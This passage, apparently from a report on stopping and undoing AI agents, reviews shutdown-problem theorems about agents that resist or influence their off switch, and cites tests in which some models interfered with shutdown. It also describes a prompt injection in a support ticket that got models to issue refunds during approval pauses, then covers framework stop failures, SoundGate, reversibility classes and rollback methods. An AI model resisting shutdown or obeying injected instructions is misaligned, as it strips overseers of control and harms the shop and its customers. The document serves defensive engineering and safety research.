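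According to the second theorem, an agent that distinguishes well enough between outcomes to be useful will usually have a preference about the button. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It finds between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with two. It must then prefer a short run with four facts to that long run, and a long run with three facts to that short run. For each short run, there can therefore be at most one long run that the agent likes equally well. This means that it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one, and in those cases it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

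The third theorem covers cases where an agent must give something up now to control the button later. An agent that is even slightly patient will do so in some cases, and a more patient agent will give up more. The fact-finding agent might settle for fewer facts today if that kept it running tomorrow. This is awkward for designers, because an agent with no patience would be almost useless.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

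The second and third theorems assume Completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. People often violate this. Someone with job offers in Paris and Rome may have no preference between them, and still have none after the Paris employer adds £100 to the salary. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra £100 would have made them prefer Paris. Thornley calls this kind of lack of preference a preferential gap.

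He proposes training agents to have such gaps between runs of different lengths. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between any short run and any long one. It could then do its work well without having a reason to give up anything to prolong its run.

Thorstad describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents along these lines in small grid games. The agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed the end of the game. Cullen and colleagues wanted them to choose each game length equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length they chose. The agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

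Thorstad objects that this design has a high "safety tax", meaning that it gives up performance for safety. An agent that could collect one coin in a short game or 100 in a long one would still choose the short game half the time and average about 50. The possible loss has no upper limit. This is a serious problem for an agent that ought to keep itself running, such as one that maintains its own server. It should matter much less for the refund agent, which normally has no legitimate way to affect when the shop switches it off.

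The experiment also leaves a gap in the safety argument. An agent that chooses each length equally often has no systematic preference for a longer life, but it still presses the delay button in about half of its games. Giving up Completeness blocks two of Thornley's proofs without guaranteeing that the agent will leave its button alone.

### Other ways around the theorems

Thorstad's main reply to Thornley is that a request to stop changes the situation. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that receives a shutdown request may conclude that carrying on would be disastrous. If it cares about people's wishes, it may also object to disobeying them, which would violate Thornley's assumption that tampering itself doesn't matter to the agent.

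The argument about what the agent may conclude depends on the same reasoning as the off-switch game, so Carey's faulty agent is a problem for it too. Thornley answers the argument about disobedience by arguing that engineers understand too little about trained systems to be confident that an aversion to tampering is general and strong enough to hold in every likely situation. Thorstad considers only shutdowns that would prevent an existential catastrophe, and thinks an agent would have to be remarkably unconcerned with human wishes to ignore an emphatic warning. His case is weaker for everyday stops, because an employee who halts the refund agent over a suspicious £60 gives it much less reason to think that carrying on would be terrible.

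Another approach is to rank the agent's goals strictly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward score can guarantee every property of an agent that accepts correction across environments where it can switch itself off or tamper with its rewards. The paper proposes separate scores, with safety always taking priority over the task, so that no number of completed refunds could justify disabling the off switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of a game in which the agent tries to satisfy human preferences, so researchers need not choose between Thornley's approach and that of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

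### From accepting a stop to stopping

None of these proofs is about a language model. Developers train such a model to predict text and then adjust it with examples and rewards. They don't give it a table of action values, as in Q-learning, or program it to maximise expected utility, as in the off-switch game. Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents but still assume stable preferences, and a language model may choose differently when someone rewords the prompt. The proofs therefore cannot establish whether the refund agent will resist a stop or accept it. Tests of models told to shut down are more direct evidence. Perez credits engineers with real progress on resistance to shutdown but concludes that nobody has found a robust solution.

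Even a fully cooperative model may not be enough to shut a system down. *Human Control* (2023) separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, and counts the system as shut down only when any subagents have stopped too. If the refund agent's model accepts a stop, it will request no more tool calls. But the payment service may still be processing the last ten calls, and another agent that the refund agent started may still be sending emails.

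The shop can also stop an uncooperative model by having the agent program refuse every tool call the model makes after a stop order. This works much like Carey's hard-coded shutdown, and both fail if the model can bypass them.

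## Tests of stop mechanisms in agent software

Perez reviews controlled tests in which some models interfered with a shutdown, though these tests do not establish how deployed systems behave. A company can stop the agent program itself without relying on the model's cooperation. But the program's stop functions can also fail, even when the model does not resist.

### The moment of the stop

Suppose an employee stops the refund agent while ten requests are in progress and others are waiting. The program can simply leave the waiting requests alone. The ten in progress have reached different steps:

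- Three are reading the order. The program can drop them, because they have changed nothing.
- Two have edited the order record but have not yet paid. The program must either make the payment or restore the record.
- Three have sent a payment request and received no answer. The money may or may not have moved, so the shop has to ask the payment service before it does anything else.
- Two have paid and still have to email the customer. The program can send the emails, provided the payments were correct.

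This agent would be in a safe state when no waiting request can start, every payment has a known outcome and every order record matches the money paid. The agent may need time to reach this state after the employee presses stop.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) counts an action as done once the tool can no longer take it back on its own, for example after it has handed an email over for delivery. A stop can prevent an action only before that point. A post on the engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) therefore recommends that tools work in two stages. The tool first prepares the action, such as by composing an email, and then checks that it still has permission before completing it. If someone has pressed stop in the meantime, the tool discards the email. Engineers have to build these two stages into each tool separately.

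For the refund agent, the delay before the stop costs far more than the work in progress. At 30 refunds a minute, an agent stopped 15 minutes after its first error has paid 450 refunds. If a third of them are £60 too high, the shop has lost £9,000. Letting all ten requests in progress finish would add about £200, whereas stopping a minute earlier would save £600. The shop would therefore gain more from an alert that catches the fault sooner than from cancelling the requests in progress. For an agent about to delete a customer database, cancelling the call in progress matters more, because that single call could do all the damage.

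### Where someone can halt an agent

Perez identifies six sites at which someone can halt an agent, and none of them stops everything.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there stops | What it can leave running or undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Model provider | New text, and so new tool calls | Tool calls the model has already requested |
| Access to tools and services | Deployer | The agent's use of that tool | The agent program, which may retry or find another route |
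| The agent program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | That copy of the program | Calls already sent, and any copy started elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model's answers to requests | The agent program and the calls it has issued |
| Chips | Chip maker or regulator | Access to processors | Chips already in use, since export controls cover buying them, not running them |
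| Power supply | Electricity company or data centre | The equipment at that location | Effects elsewhere; the cut may also corrupt the logs |

Perez adds that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face revealed another possible site, the channel through which the agents exchanged messages.

The shop controls the agent's access to tools and perhaps the program's server. It would be better to stop accepting requests, block new payments and then settle the requests in progress before shutting down the program or its server, because the program may hold the only up-to-date list of those unfinished requests.

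Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divide the ways to halt an AI system into "intervention levels", from physical infrastructure up to software (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026, *AI Kill Switches*). They call whoever can carry out a halt at a given level its "intervention owner", who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. They add that a halt at any level can be narrow or broad. A network operator could block one address or cut connections between many, and a data centre could disconnect one chip or the whole building.

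Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will end the incident. Someone then has to find and contact the owner of each mechanism and check that the halt worked. For a faulty refund agent, blocking its payments should be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped its test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, because nobody knows at first where it is running.

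### Approval, cancellation, timeouts and revocation

Engineers have four common ways to hold back or stop an agent's actions:

- An approval gate pauses the agent program before a chosen action, saves its progress and waits for a person to approve or reject.
- Cancellation ends a run that someone no longer wants.
- A timeout ends a run or a tool call that has taken too long.
- Revocation cancels the agent's credentials, which are the passwords or digital keys that let it use a service.

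An approval gate is different from permission to use a tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a preprint on LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's agent toolkit, reports that agent frameworks expose tools without authorising each call. An agent with access to a refund tool could therefore refund the wrong order or amount unless the builder or the payment service adds a check.

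Revocation works, as Perez points out, whatever the model produces. If the shop revokes the payment key, the payment service will refuse new requests.

However, revoking that key does not recall payments the service has already accepted. It also does not affect the email account, so the agent might keep telling customers about refunds that never arrive. The shop should also give the agent its own key. If the agent shares one with the checkout, revoking it would stop ordinary sales too, so staff might hesitate.

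### Six frameworks tested

Many companies build their agents with a framework, a ready-made kit that supplies much of the agent program, including its stop functions. In a single-author preprint published in July 2026, Khan, an independent researcher in London, tested approval gates, cancellation and timeouts in six open-source frameworks.

Khan tested the frameworks without an AI model, using very small programs in which each tool logged its action, so the log showed whether the action happened before or after a stop. Khan defined what would count as a failure before running each test. The results were the same in at least three separate computing environments.

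| Framework | Another action goes ahead during an approval pause | Finished work repeats after approval | Action happens after cancellation | Action happens after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
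| CrewAI | Has no approval gate before actions | Not tested | Yes, for some tools | Yes, and it reports the timeout only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Khan calls the failure in the second column a "sibling leak" and ranks it as the most severe. Frameworks often run several actions at once, and an approval gate pauses only its own branch. For example, an agent might ask an employee to approve an £80 refund and, in the same step, email the customer that the money is on its way. If the employee rejects the refund, the email has already gone. Deciding faster would not help, because in Khan's tests the other action finished before anyone could respond.

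To find out when this happens, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph, each with one approval gate. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the gate went ahead during the pause. None of the 363 actions behind the gate did, nor did any of the 331 on other branches that were due in a later step. A builder can therefore prevent many leaks in LangGraph by putting each important action behind an approval gate rather than in the same step as one.

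It is debatable whether the leak is a fault. A framework developer could argue that nobody asked for approval of the email, so the program did what its builder told it to. Khan points out that LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which suggests the whole workflow, but leaves it to the developers to decide whether the behaviour is a bug. Either way, an employee who clicks "reject" could easily believe that the program has done nothing.

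The other three failures are easier to recognise as faults:

- Finished work can repeat, which Khan calls "replay double-execution". Suppose the agent pays a £20 refund and then, in the same step, pauses to ask whether it may also waive a delivery charge. When the employee says yes, LangGraph restarts the step from the beginning and pays the £20 again. LangGraph's documentation warns of this behaviour. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work.
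- A cancelled action can still happen, which Khan calls an "orphan". Frameworks often hand a slow tool call to a separate worker thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program. Cancelling the run ends the wait for that thread but not the thread itself. The employee sees that the run has been cancelled, and the payment goes through a moment later.
- An action can happen after its deadline, which Khan calls a "zombie". The program reports that the payment timed out, but the payment service receives it anyway. If staff then pay the customer by hand, she gets the money twice.

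The differences between frameworks suggest that engineers can avoid some of these failures. OpenAI's framework, for example, does not allow a timeout on a type of tool that it could not interrupt. Some Python tools stopped cleanly when Khan wrote them in a form that the framework could interrupt, but equivalent JavaScript tools did not. This makes cancellation hard to trust, since the person who presses the button is unlikely to know how the tool was written.

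Switching to sturdier workflow software would solve only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records each completed step so that a program can resume after a crash. Temporal did not repeat finished work, but another action still went ahead during an approval pause. Actions could also happen after they were cancelled or timed out, as Temporal's documentation warns.

These results apply to the framework versions Khan tested, and later releases may behave differently. Khan did not test revocation or closed commercial agent services, whose software outsiders cannot inspect in the same way.

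### How often live models trigger the leak

The framework tests do not measure how often a model creates the conditions for these failures. Khan therefore connected four models to LangGraph and gave each model three tasks, 100 times per task. A model triggered a leak if it requested an important action, such as a transfer, together with a harmless lookup.

| Model | Runs with a leak, out of 300 |
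|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0 |

In total, 215 of the 1,200 runs (18%) leaked. Khan chose the three tasks for their tendency to trigger the leak, so this figure does not estimate how often agents fail in use. In a wider set of ten tasks, also written for the study, GPT-4o made the risky combination of requests in 14% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. GPT-4o, which caused most of the leaks, dates from 2024.

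The test workflow also put the transfer on a branch beside the approval gate. Once a model made the risky combination of requests, the leak followed every time, which Khan acknowledges was predictable from the earlier tests. The 18% therefore reflects the workflow's design as well as the models' behaviour, and it would probably have been much lower if the gate had been directly in front of the transfer.

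Khan also ran GPT-4o and a Claude model on more ordinary work, using customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark by other researchers that simulates a shop and an airline. The models usually looked up information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. Of the 71 groups of tool calls that included an important action, none had the combination that caused these leaks, because none also included a harmless lookup.

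GPT-4o requested two or more important actions at once in nine of its 52 groups, so approving or rejecting one would not have held back the others. The Claude model never did this. Khan concludes that the problem is "latent" in everyday use, meaning that the frameworks do not prevent it, but it seldom appears because models usually take one action at a time.

That habit may be weaker when a task calls for two separate actions. Khan gave GPT-4o five such tasks, including one to release new software and notify people, and it requested both actions together in all 500 runs. Khan again chose tasks that allow this behaviour, but the refund agent's work has the same structure, because the agent pays a customer and then emails her. Its builder could reduce the risk by making the program wait for the payment result before allowing the email.

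An attacker could also create these conditions. In one test, a customer-support ticket contained hidden instructions to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. In all 121 cases, the refund went through while the program was waiting for approval.

Khan also searched public bug trackers and found 13 reports of these kinds of failure, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. The other five concerned several approvals pending at once, a risk for builders who plan to require approval for every action. None described an action that went ahead while someone was deciding whether to approve it. Such failures may be rare, or the people affected may not have noticed them.

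### A gate outside the framework

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every important action must pass through. Before a tool pays a refund or sends an email, it asks SoundGate for permission. SoundGate applies four rules:

1. If an action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
2. If someone has rejected an action, keep refusing it.
3. Release each action only once.
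4. If someone has cancelled a run, refuse all its later actions.

The framework may still restart a step or leave a worker thread running, but the gate will block the resulting payment request. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, none leaked. SoundGate also blocked the failures found in all six frameworks. Part of the improvement in the live runs probably came from requiring approval for the important action itself, which the original workflow did not do.

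The third rule depends on giving each action a suitable label. If the shop labels refunds by order number alone, SoundGate will block a legitimate second refund when a customer returns another item from the same order. If the agent program creates a new label for every attempt, SoundGate will not detect a repeated payment. A label that combines the order and the returned item would avoid both problems in most cases.

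#### Verification

Khan checked the gate's rules with several mathematical tools. One examined every possible order of events for a small number of runs and actions, about 75 million states in the largest case. Another proved that the rules hold for any number of runs and actions.

These checks apply to a model of the gate's decision rules, not to the complete running program. To test whether the code follows the model, Khan ran the same 12 million random operations through both, and the results never differed. Khan describes this as evidence, not proof. The work also uncovered two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice. Finding them is a good reason to take the verification seriously, though Khan designed both the gate and the tests.

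#### Cost

In 20 customer-service episodes with automatic approval, SoundGate typically added about one millisecond to each important action and refused no legitimate ones. The agent's success varied between runs with and without the gate, but 20 episodes are too few to measure a small effect on performance.

A company that needs the gate's decisions to survive a crash has to save them to disk, which typically takes about 7 to 11 milliseconds per action. In this mode, the gate handled up to 12,000 actions a second on one computer, far more than the refund agent's two tool calls a second.

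The code that connects a tool to the gate is also short, at 22 lines in Python. Finding every tool that can affect the outside world takes more work. A shop might connect its main payment tool and forget an old script that issues store credit.

#### Assumptions

All of SoundGate's guarantees depend on nothing bypassing it. If the forgotten script can reach the payment service directly, the gate cannot hold or refuse its requests. Khan's stronger version uses Linux to block a tool from connecting to anything on the network except the gate. The script would then fail with an error, which staff would probably notice, instead of quietly issuing credit. Actions that do not use the network, such as changing a shared file, need separate restrictions.

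If the gate fails, the tools must not act, so the shop would pay no refunds until the gate was running again. That is inconvenient but sensible for payments. A held action can also wait indefinitely if nobody decides on it. Khan tested a timer that automatically rejects such actions, which would suit refunds better than urgent work, where not acting may itself cause harm.

SoundGate would have blocked any new payments after the refund agent was stopped, but it would not have shortened the 15 minutes that passed before someone stopped it. It also cannot detect unwise approvals or reverse payments it has already released.

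## Undoing what an agent has done

A gate like SoundGate can hold or refuse a payment, but once it has released one, the shop must find another way to undo the payment. Whether the shop can do so depends largely on what it saved, recorded and agreed with other companies before the agent acted.

### When an action is reversible

In automated planning, the branch of computer science that works out sequences of actions, an action is reversible if further actions can restore the state that preceded it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how later researchers replaced this yes-or-no test with degrees of reversibility, for example by training programs to estimate how easily they could return to an earlier state.

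The strict test can give odd results. Waghmare and Sufi used an agent's tools to create a table in a small database and then delete it. In one setup, the deletion left behind a new, empty internal table, so the action failed the strict test, although hardly anyone would care about the difference. In another, someone else added a row to the table before it was deleted. The action passed because the database matched its starting state, even though that person's row was lost.

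Cancelling a flight that an agent booked may incur a fee, and a cloud service may keep deleted files for only 30 days. An engineer therefore needs to know how much an undo costs, how long it stays available and what else it changes.

### Two sets of classes

Zhai and colleagues sort an agent's actions into four classes, and Waghmare and Sufi into five.

| What an undo can achieve | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Example |
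|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to undo | Idempotent (I) | R0, no effect | Reading an order |
| Exact restoration | Reversible (R) | R1, restorable | Editing an order record after saving the old version |
| An acceptable result through a later action | Compensable (K) | R2, compensable at a limited, known cost | Booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fee |
| Recovery only through a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | No separate class | R3, hard to recover | Changing who has access to an account |
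| No adequate remedy | Irreversible (X) | R4, irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a file |

Zhai and colleagues use "idempotent" in an unusual sense. Programmers normally use the word for an action that has the same effect however often it runs. Such an action can still change something, as setting a price to £20 does.

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy for each class. An agent may take R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it reports them afterwards. It should ask before R2 actions or stay within an agreed budget, ask before every R3 action, and never take an R4 action on its own. If the shop can reclaim refunds at a known cost, it could let the agent pay them up to a daily limit. If reclaiming the money depends on each customer's goodwill, R3 fits better and the agent has to ask before each refund.

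The two papers classify sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because deleting it does not remove what the recipient has learned. They do not allow a company to lower this rating.

Which view is better depends on what the email contains. A correction repairs most of the damage if the refund agent states the wrong amount, but none if it sends one customer's address and order history to another. The R4 rule is sensible for a tool that can send any text to anyone, but excessive for one that can only fill an amount into a fixed message.

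An agent can also disclose information while it appears only to be reading. If it has seen a customer's record, it could put some of that data in the web address of the next page it requests. Waghmare and Sufi therefore built a guard that, once the agent has read data, treats any action that could send data out as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list.

The guard was tested on 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of these runs, a successful attack could be linked to a particular action. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simple rule that asks before every change. It would have asked before the other 11 only because it counts web pages as a possible leak. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked 1,904 times, nine more than the simple rule. Because the runs were recordings,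 they do not show whether a person would have refused approval.

### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues summarise a task in one number, the reversibility ratio:

ρ = (available tools in class I or R) ÷ (all available tools)

The refund agent has four tools. Reading an order is in class I. Editing the record is in class R if the shop keeps the old version. Sending an email is in class K. Paying a refund is in class K if the shop can reclaim the money and in class X if it can't. The ratio is therefore 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

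This ratio leaves out much of what matters to the shop. An agreement that lets the shop reclaim payments would be a large improvement, but it would only move the payment tool from X to K and leave the ratio at 0.5. Giving the agent a tool for reading the returns policy would raise the ratio to 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 without making any mistake easier to undo. The order of the steps doesn't affect the ratio either, because it counts tools rather than each use of them.

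Zhai and colleagues also claim that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × n actions that take money or effort to undo. This is right for the refund agent, which uses each tool once per request, because two of its four actions, the payment and the email, are of this kind. But if the agent read nine records for each refund, it would take 12 actions, and the formula would predict at least six such actions when there would still be only two. The claim needs an assumption about how often the agent uses each tool.

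Their experiments give the ratio limited support. The agent did worse when some actions were hard to undo, but the exact proportion of such actions made little difference. In three simulated tasks, an agent planned an event, arranged travel or published a report, and the user changed the request partway through. Another model scored the result from 1 to 5. With their method for undoing conflicting work, the average score was 3.70 when every tool was in class I or R, 3.06 at a ratio of 0.75, 2.84 at 0.5 and 2.92 at 0.25.

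### Saved copies

A snapshot is a copy of data at one moment. To use one safely, the agent program saves a copy of the order record and confirms that the copy exists before changing the record. Before restoring the copy, it checks whether anyone has edited the record in the meantime. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, if the program cannot save a copy, the action goes back to its original, riskier class.

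Restoring a whole saved file erases any later edits, so Waghmare and Sufi also tested two methods that avoid this, using files that someone else had edited after the agent. The first restored a file only if nobody had changed it since the agent did, which protected the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. The second, a three-way merge, compared the saved version, the agent's version and the current one. It removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's if the two were in separate paragraphs. If both edits affected the same line, it changed nothing and left the decision to a person.

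The refund agent's record is easier to correct because it has separate fields. If the agent wrongly changed the refund amount and the customer then changed her address, the program can restore the old amount and keep the new address.

An undo command can also reverse the wrong change. In a test with Git, which stores successive versions of software as "commits", a colleague added a commit after the agent's. The command to go back one commit then removed the colleague's commit from the current version and kept the agent's. Checking first that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented this.

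Even an ordinary action such as closing a browser tab may be reversible in one setup and not in another. Reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered it from a more elaborate editor. Waghmare and Sufi ran the browsers in different ways, so the browser itself may not explain the difference. Even so, a company should test an undo in its own setup before relying on it.

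### Drafts and delays

Making a change provisional is often easier than undoing it later. With staged changes, the agent works on a draft that takes effect only after a check. The refund agent could add payments to a list, and a program could compare each one with the price of the returned item before releasing it. That check would have caught every £80 refund for a £20 item.

With delayed execution, payments go out automatically after a set time unless someone stops them first. The faulty agent ran for twenty minutes and overpaid by £12,000. If the shop had held every payment for ten minutes, only those requested in the first ten minutes would have gone out by the time the agent stopped. Staff could have cancelled the other 300, limiting the loss to £6,000. A half-hour delay would have let them prevent the whole loss.

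Most customers would not notice a half-hour wait for a refund, but the same delay would be less acceptable for an agent that blocks stolen cards. The delay helps only if someone looks for faults while the payments are waiting. The shop must also hold the emails, or customers will read about refunds that staff later cancel.

### Sagas

When a task needs several companies' systems, no single snapshot covers all of them. The usual solution is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced for databases in 1987. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts it to AI agents.

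A saga divides a long task into steps T₁, …, Tₙ. Each step Tᵢ either finishes or leaves no trace, and each has a compensating action Cᵢ. If step Tⱼ fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order, from Cⱼ₋₁ back to C₁.

In Chang and Geng's example, an agent books a trip to Germany with a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne, a Cologne hotel and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the program cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight, which may incur three cancellation fees. A better program would first look for another hotel.

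A saga lets others see unfinished work. Between two steps, a warehouse employee might see an order marked as refunded although the payment later fails. An alternative is two-phase commit, in which every service guarantees that it can complete its part before any of them does. Chang and Geng note that this gives stronger consistency but can leave agents waiting while the outcome is uncertain. The shop's payment and email services would also have to support the protocol.

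For the refund agent, the saga has three steps that change something:

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the order record | Restore the old entry | Decisions that staff made using the wrong entry |
| Pay the refund | Reclaim the money | A fee, an annoyed customer or an unrecovered debt |
| Email the customer | Send a correction | The customer's memory of the first email |

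Suppose the payment fails because the customer has closed her account. If the email comes last, the agent has not sent it yet, so the program only needs to restore the record. If the agent emails her before paying, it must also tell her that the promised refund has not gone through. Putting the email last therefore avoids one compensating action, though the reversibility ratio is 0.5 in both cases.

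The order of the steps does not help when every step succeeds and the shop discovers the mistake afterwards. The customer who got £80 instead of £20 has both the money and the email. Reversing the whole saga would reclaim all £80, although the shop owes her £20. It is better to reclaim £60 and correct the record to show a £20 refund.

Undoing the steps in strict reverse order would also mean sending the correction email first, before the shop knows whether it can recover the money. Instead, the shop should try to reclaim the £60, update the record with the result and then write to her. Even if the shop has a legal right to the money, the record should show an £80 payment and a £60 debt if the attempt fails, because restoring a false record would hide the loss.

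Chang and Geng handle such cases by recording which steps depend on which, so the program can work out what to compensate. Their system also records the reasons for each action and uses separate, narrowly focused AI agents to check plans. They tested it on four planning problems and compared it with four models working alone.

In one problem, a family has to collect relatives and cook a turkey by 6 p.m., but one flight arrives three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for the hour-long drive to the airport and moved dinner to 6:30. SagaLLM went back to the last saved plan and checked the new one against the original constraints. This is useful evidence about keeping track of constraints but little evidence about recovering money, because the system only had to cancel entries in a schedule.

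### How far back to go

If a program detects a mistake partway through a task, starting again would discard the good work as well. Zhai and colleagues propose undoing everything from the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with what the user now wants, and keeping everything before it. They prove that this minimises the work of undoing and repeating steps if going further back never takes less work and the earlier steps remain valid.

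In the main tests, with the model DeepSeek-V3, this rule scored 3.07 and discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps. Starting again scored 3.17 but discarded an average of 11.41. The rule did worse with Claude Haiku 4.5, scoring 2.07, compared with 2.48 for starting again and 2.08 for ignoring the user's change. A weaker model may be unable to make a good new plan even after the program has undone the right steps. The tools were simulated, so every compensating action was available.

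If the shop applied the rule to the faulty twenty minutes as one long run, it would undo everything after the first overpayment, including most of the 400 correct refunds. Each request should be its own saga, so that reversing one refund does not affect the others.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies undo to agents that repair faults in cloud computing systems. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the system divides a repair into limited batches of actions and saves a checkpoint for each. It measures the severity of the fault as a single number, which it uses to decide whether to keep or reverse a batch. An "undo agent" keeps a list of the actions taken and works backwards through it.

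Chen and colleagues report that STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Many cloud repairs can be undone because they change settings that a program can easily record and restore, but an agent that emails customers cannot undo those emails in the same way.

Much less evidence comes from ordinary use. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reviews research on reliable computing systems, including *STRATUS*. It concludes that evidence for rollback and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. It identifies only one study of agent applications in production, not counting agents that operate clouds.

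### Restoring the agent's memory

Returning the agent's working context to an earlier checkpoint does nothing to the outside world, and the mismatch can make the agent repeat an action:

1. The program saves a checkpoint just before the agent pays a £20 refund.
2. The payment service accepts the payment.
3. The program crashes before it saves the result.
4. The program restarts from the checkpoint, which contains no sign of the payment.
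5. The agent sees an unpaid refund and pays another £20.

If each payment carries a label like the ones SoundGate needs, the payment service can reject the second request. But the model may act differently on the second attempt, for example by issuing store credit through a different service, which would not recognise the label. The shop therefore needs a record of completed outside actions that restoring a checkpoint does not erase. Waghmare and Sufi mention a system called ACRFence that keeps such a record for irreversible effects and uses it to restrict retries.

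Conversely, if staff restore the order record but leave the agent's context unchanged, the agent may still act as if the customer has her refund.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores the agent's surroundings and its context together but keeps lessons from the failed attempt. A reviewing model examines the run when the agent asks for help or after a certain number of steps. If the review leads to a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint before the problem arose. It then saves what the agent learned as a record of past events. For example, the agent may remember that it found a key in a drawer, but it must not assume that it still has the key.

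Yu and colleagues tested this method on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require web and file tools. Across three models, its average success rate was 3 to 6.6 percentage points above that of the best competing method. On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, success rates were:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No recovery method | 67.9% |
| Going back without keeping lessons | 69.4% |
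| Keeping lessons without going back | 70.5% |
| Both | 76.8% |

Restoring an earlier state at the wrong time can make an agent perform worse. GA-Rollback, another method that restores earlier states, averaged 47.7% across the three sets of tasks with DeepSeek-V3, while an agent with no recovery method averaged 62.9%. GA-Rollback went back about three times per science task, whereas Yu and colleagues' method did so about once. In all these tests, the experimenters could restore the relevant parts of the agent's environment, so the results do not apply to an agent that has already paid a stranger.

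Mistakes are harder to undo when an agent keeps memories between tasks, because one bad memory can lead to many actions. Suppose the refund agent stores the note "refund the whole order" and uses it for a month. Deleting the note would prevent new mistakes, but the shop could find the old ones only if it had recorded which refunds relied on the note.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to always-on agents and found rollback in only 27, or about 6%. Rollback was the rarest of the ten capabilities the review looked for, while 269 works dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. Common benchmarks give researchers little reason to close the gap, because they check whether an agent acted correctly but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong action.

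The figure of 27 probably overstates what the field can do for a shop, because it combines restoring an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues say the last is even rarer. But they selected works for their relevance to stored information, so the survey may miss general research on reversing payments or database changes.

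### Refusing actions without an undo

An agent program can also check whether an action can be undone before allowing it. In Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, a person writes down how each tool's effects could be undone, and the system gives each undo step a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse keeps its full weight, which reflects the person's confidence in the entry. An inverse that works only under some condition, such as before a deadline, counts if the condition holds. A compensating action loses part of its score, and an irreversible or external effect scores 0.

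The lowest-scoring step determines the score for the whole sequence, and POLAR rejects any sequence that scores below 0.80. For example, cancelling a booking with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 for the fee would score 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81 and pass. With a loss of 0.2, it would score 0.72 and fail.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and industry. The table shows the change in average task score, which runs from 0 to 1, compared with an agent without the check.

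| Industry | Models that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.182 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.119 (Qwen3.5-27B) |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.029 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.242 (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.053 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.060 (Qwen3.5-27B) |

POLAR improved eight of the 18 results. The largest gains were on airline tasks, where the four weaker models each gained more than 0.1 but the two stronger ones scored lower. Kang and colleagues also compared POLAR with adapted versions of two other systems, one that uses another model to check actions and one that requires a registered compensating action, as in SagaLLM. On airline tasks, POLAR beat the first system with all six models and the second with four of them.

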